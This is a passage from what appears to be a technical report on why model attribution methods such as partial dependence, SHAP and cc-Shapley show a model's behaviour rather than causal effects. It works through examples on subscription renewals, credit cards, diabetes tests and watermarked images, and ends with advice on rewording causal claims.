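| Ad spend | None | Rises | The company spends more on heavy users and after upgrades |
| Sales calls | Positive | Rises too little | Interactions, which result from calls, get much of the credit |
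| Economy | Positive | Rises by about the right amount | None: it is independent of everything else |

The formulas show why the discount curve slopes the wrong way. Raising the discount from zero to its maximum of 50% adds 0.175 to the log odds, or about 4 percentage points for a customer with an even chance of renewing. Customers with a need of −1 get an average discount of 31%, compared with 19% for those with a need of 1 (the standard deviation of need is about 1). The larger discount adds 0.04 to the log odds, but the lower need subtracts 2.52, about 60 times as much. The model is given the discount but not the need, so it learns that large discounts go with lost customers.

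The attribution is faithful to the model, whose predictions do rise with the number of bugs reported. A finance department can use that relationship to forecast revenue. It is a problem only if someone concludes that more bugs would bring more renewals.

Few people would believe that conclusion, but many would believe that advertising increases renewals. The error with ad spend is also of a different kind, because the model includes both causes of ad spend, usage and the time since the last upgrade. Ad spend adds no information to those two features, so a perfect regression would give it no weight. But XGBoost favours simple models, and ad spend combines two useful features in one column.

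Sales calls have the opposite problem. Each call adds 0.035 to the log odds directly, 0.105 through the extra interaction and about 0.126 by increasing the customer's need, for a total of roughly 0.27. Dillon and colleagues suggest removing the interactions column from the model to recover the full effect. But in their simulation need also affects usage, discounts and bug reports, so those columns would still absorb part of the effect. In their demonstration, they train a model on sales calls alone, and its curve is closer to the true effect. This works because nothing in the simulation influences who gets a call.

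### What double machine learning can repair

When the data include all the confounders, causal inference methods can often remove their influence. Dillon and colleagues use double machine learning:

1. Train a model to predict the feature of interest, such as ad spend, from the possible confounders.
2. Train a second model to predict the outcome from the same confounders.
3. Subtract each model's predictions from the actual values, and regress what is left of the outcome on what is left of the feature. The slope estimates the average effect.

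For ad spend, the method correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). That p-value alone doesn't show that the effect is zero. In the simulation, usage and the time since the last upgrade determine ad spend except for a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99, so the data contain little information about the separate effect of ad spend.

Double machine learning estimated a large negative effect for discounts, although the true effect is positive. The part of the discount that remains after step 1 still depends on the customer's need, which nobody measured. The company could avoid this by giving discounts at random. If it can't, partial randomisation may be enough, such as emailing randomly chosen customers to encourage them to try a feature.

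### When partial dependence is a causal effect

Partial dependence can be a causal effect under certain conditions. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that its formula is the same as one that Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects from observational data. Pearl's back-door adjustment formula is

E[ Y | do(X = x) ] = Σ E[ Y | X = x, Z = z ] P(Z = z)

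Here Y is the outcome, X the feature and Z the features to adjust for, and the sum runs over the values of Z. The notation do(X = x) means setting X to x, as in an experiment, instead of observing that it equals x. If the model's prediction equals E[Y | X, Z] and Z contains all the other features, the right-hand side is the partial dependence.

If the conditions hold, the 0.05 step in the partial dependence plot for having a second card means that the default rate would be 5 percentage points higher if everyone had a second card than if nobody did. The same reading would apply to a SHAP dependence plot of an additive model.

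The most demanding condition is no unmeasured confounding. Pearl's criterion requires the features in Z to block every back-door path, meaning every chain of causal arrows that connects the feature to the outcome and begins with an arrow pointing into the feature. In the example at the start of this section, a path through job loss is unblocked, so partial dependence gives 0.05 when the true effect is zero. *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models”* (Zhao, 2024) explains that this condition holds automatically if Y is the model's prediction, because a model has no hidden inputs.

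Z also mustn't include consequences of the feature. If having a second card leads people to borrow more, holding the balance fixed removes that part of the card's effect. The feature can't be a consequence of the outcome either. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who uses students' grades to predict how many hours they studied. The prediction may be good, but adding points to a student's grade won't change how long the student studied.

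The data also need overlap: each value of the feature must occur with every combination of the other features' values. If everyone with a high balance had a second card, the model would have to extrapolate the risk for people with a high balance and no second card. An error of 0.10 in that estimate would change the partial dependence at C = 0 by 0.036, which is most of the 0.05 effect.

Even with the right features, a model may estimate the outcome badly. Zhao and Hastie trained three kinds of model to predict the fuel economy of 398 cars, and the partial dependence curves for acceleration sloped in different directions, at most one of which can be right. The model of the subscription data includes all the confounders of ad spend, so its misleading curve for ad spend also comes from poor estimation.

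Finally, the change has to be well defined. People with C = 0 in the loan data may never have opened a second card, but an applicant who asks for advice would be closing one, which could affect repayment differently.

Zhao and Hastie use the plots to suggest hypotheses. In data on Boston house prices, the curves for air pollution are nearly flat up to a nitric oxide concentration of about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where the predicted price drops. They assume pollution doesn't cause any of the other features, but they leave open whether the drop is causal or due to remaining confounding. They say the plots shouldn't replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

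### Direct and total effects

Earlier sections treated 0.26 of the 0.31 gap between slices as confounding. Whether that is right depends on why people with a second card have higher balances, which neither the model nor the attribution can tell us:

| Why cards and high balances go together | Effect of a second card on the average score |
|---|---|
| Cards lead people to run up high balances | 0.31 |
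| High balances lead people to get a second card | 0.05 |
| Something else causes both | 0.05 |

If cards cause the whole difference in balances, giving a card to people without one would raise their average score by the full 0.31. This is the total effect, and the direct effect is the 0.05 that remains when the balance is held fixed. The data, the model and the faithful attribution are the same in all three rows.

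Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, in *Causal Dependence Plots*, show how to draw the total effect on a model's predictions. The analyst supplies a causal graph of the features, with an equation for each arrow or set of arrows, and then:

1. sets the feature to a chosen value in one row;
2. uses the equations to update every feature that depends on it, keeping the row's own noise;
3. runs the model on the updated row;
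4. repeats this for the other rows and values, and plots the average prediction at each value.

If you leave out step 2, you get partial dependence. Loftus and colleagues prove that a partial dependence plot with its ICE curves shows the direct effect on the prediction, whatever the causal graph.

Direct and total effects can even have opposite signs. In their main example, parents' income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salary S:

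F = 2P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise

Suppose a model has learned the salary formula exactly. The changes in its average prediction, starting from P = 0, are:

| P | Average F after the change in P | Direct effect (F unchanged) | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

A partial dependence plot would show that higher parental income lowers the predicted salary. That is correct if funding stays the same, but in this example funding rises with income, which reverses the effect. Loftus and colleagues found a similar reversal in a neural network trained on measurements of proteins in human cells. When they changed the protein PKA along with everything downstream of it, the prediction for another protein rose, but partial dependence, ALE and SHAP all showed an overall fall.

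Total effects depend on the causal graph, and Loftus and colleagues show that a wrong graph gives a misleading plot. They recommend drawing the range of curves from several plausible graphs. For the second card, this range would run from 0.05 to 0.31, but it would still describe only the score. To learn how the card affects defaults, you would also need a model that predicts defaults correctly after the change.

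The total effect can be large even for a feature that the model doesn't use. If the bank removes the card from its formula, the direct effect is zero, but the total effect is 0.26 if cards lead to high balances. Zhao argues that explanations of black-box models are meaningful only when they are causal, using a similar example in which a model returns one input unchanged and a second input partly determines the first. An applicant deciding whether to open a card would want to know the total effect. But an auditor checking whether the formula contains the card needs the direct effect, and can find it without a causal graph.

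### A large breakfast and a lower predicted risk

A feature can also deserve a large attribution when it has no relationship with the outcome at all. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine patients who eat breakfast before a diabetes test, although their doctor told them not to. Their blood glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4B + 40D + noise

where B is the carbohydrates eaten, in grams, and D is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the rest. Breakfasts average 60 grams with a standard deviation of 25, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast is independent of diabetes.

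Knowing what a patient ate still improves the diagnosis. Diabetes raises glucose by 40, and without the breakfast column the other variation in glucose has a standard deviation of 14.1. Subtracting 0.4B reduces that to 10. The correct probability of diabetes is

1 / (1 + exp(−0.4 × (G − 0.4B − 109.34)))

For a patient with a glucose reading of 140, the probability of diabetes is 93% after a breakfast of 60 grams, 37% after 80 grams and 2% after 100 grams. A larger breakfast accounts for more of the high reading, which makes diabetes less likely. Glucose is a collider, a variable with two causes, here breakfast and diabetes. Comparing patients with the same reading creates a negative association between those causes. Breakfast is a suppressor, like the column with the seasonal swing described earlier.

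Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to control for a feature when you don't know whether you should, because unnecessary controls tend to hide or divide an effect, while missing controls can suggest effects that don't exist. Glucose is an exception, because controlling for it makes breakfast look protective when it has no effect.

Martin and Haufe's remedy, cc-Shapley (causal context Shapley), changes what each feature adds to a set S of other features. The contribution of feature j becomes

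E[ Y | Xⱼ, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ]

so the other features are set by intervention instead of observed. If a doctor could set a patient's glucose to 140, the reading would no longer say anything about diabetes, and neither would the breakfast. Breakfast therefore gets zero. Here are the attributions for a patient with a reading of 140 after 100 grams, using ordinary Shapley values for the best possible prediction (the conditional kind):

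| | Ordinary Shapley | cc-Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.169 | 0.169 |
| Breakfast | −0.296 | 0 |
| Sum | −0.127 | 0.169 |

The patient's probability of diabetes is 2%, which is 12.7 percentage points below the average of 15%. The ordinary Shapley values add up to this difference. The cc-Shapley values indicate a raised risk because they leave out the information about breakfast that lowered the probability. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that their values needn't add up to the prediction, which makes them hard to use for a single patient.

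The cc-Shapley method is more useful for learning which way a feature is related to the outcome. In a second simulation, raising body mass index (BMI) from 25 to 35 increases the probability of diabetes from 12% to 27%. The data also include two measures of blood sugar, and both diabetes and a higher BMI raise them. Ordinary Shapley values make a high BMI look protective, because it offers an explanation other than diabetes for a given blood sugar reading. With cc-Shapley, a high BMI correctly counts towards diabetes.

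A cc-Shapley value still isn't the effect of changing a feature. Glucose gets a high value because it is a symptom of diabetes, and lowering a patient's glucose in this simulation wouldn't cure the diabetes. *If Interpretability Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* (König, 2023) makes the general point that symptoms can help with diagnosis, but treatment has to act on causes. A related method, do-Shapley, counts only causal effects on the outcome and gives both glucose and breakfast a value of zero.

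All these methods need a causal graph. *Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn one from the data with the PC algorithm, which infers possible arrows from which variables are independent. The standard version of the algorithm assumes that no common cause is missing, so we couldn't rely on it for the subscription data, where nobody measured need. cc-Shapley is also slow to compute because it needs two new models for every combination of a feature and a set of other features.

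### The attribution is still faithful to the model

Martin and Haufe think that giving importance to suppressors makes attributions unsuitable for both science and checking models. The objection is convincing for science, since a researcher could easily mistake the negative attribution for a health benefit, but it is much weaker for checking a model. Changing the breakfast entry from 60 to 100 grams while leaving the glucose reading at 140 lowers the prediction from 93% to 2%, so an attribution of zero would hide one of the model's most important inputs. If a clinic began recording breakfasts incorrectly, its engineers would need to know that the predictions depend on that entry.

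The disagreement is partly about what attributions are for. Martin and Haufe deliberately describe the process that generated the data and ignore the details of any particular model. Under this report's definition of faithfulness, the ordinary negative attribution is correct, and the mistake is to draw a causal conclusion from it.

The same distinction matters for images. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In a second version, half of each had one, so the watermark did not help identify the animal. A third version had no watermarks. The AUC of the networks trained on the first version fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was uninformative, which shows that they used it.

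Clark and colleagues then measured what share of each attribution map lay on the watermarked area. Whether the test image had a watermark explained over 45% of the variation in this share, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. A highlighted watermark is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned to associate the watermark with a class, although researchers have interpreted such maps that way.

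Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect how conspicuous a pattern is, rather than what the model has learned. But some of the highlighting may be faithful, because a network may need to detect an uninformative watermark in order to ignore it. Watermarks affected even the networks trained without them, whose AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had one. The editing test described earlier would help show how much of the highlighting is faithful.

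### How people misread the plots

Even professional data scientists often misread attribution plots. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about two interpretability tools, including SHAP. They reported that data scientists trusted the tools too much and that few could accurately describe what the plots showed. The study wasn't specifically about causal conclusions, but people who can't say what a plot measures are unlikely to notice that it can't support a causal claim.

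People can also mistake an accurate model's predictions for causal evidence without seeing a plot. Zhao and Hastie describe a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital's policy was to send these patients straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home might have sent home some of the patients at greatest risk.

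The asthma result was surprising enough that people looked for an explanation. The ad spend result in the subscription data is more dangerous because the wrong conclusion sounds reasonable. Someone who checks only the surprising curves would leave that conclusion in the report.

### Rewrite the causal sentence

Most unsupported sentences need only small changes. The prediction should be what changes, and the sentence should mention what stays fixed:

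| Unsupported | Supported, if the attribution is faithful |
|---|---|
| A second card makes people more likely to default. | For applicants with the same balance, the model gives a score 0.05 higher to those with a second card. |
| Advertising increases renewals. | The model predicts more renewals when ad spend is higher and the other inputs stay the same. |
| Larger discounts drive customers away. | The model treats a large discount as a sign that a customer may leave. |
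| A large breakfast protects against diabetes. | At the same glucose reading, the model predicts a lower risk after a larger breakfast. |

Causal verbs are acceptable when they describe the model, as in "Changing C from 0 to 1 raises the score by 0.05". Saying that a feature "drives the prediction" is also acceptable, although readers may take it to mean that the feature drives the outcome itself.

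Avoiding causal verbs doesn't help if the next sentence recommends an action that assumes causation. A report might say that large discounts are "associated with" fewer renewals and then advise the company to offer smaller ones. That advice assumes that discounts reduce renewals, which is false in the simulation. To support the advice, the company would need an experiment, or a causal graph and data that meet the conditions for back-door adjustment.
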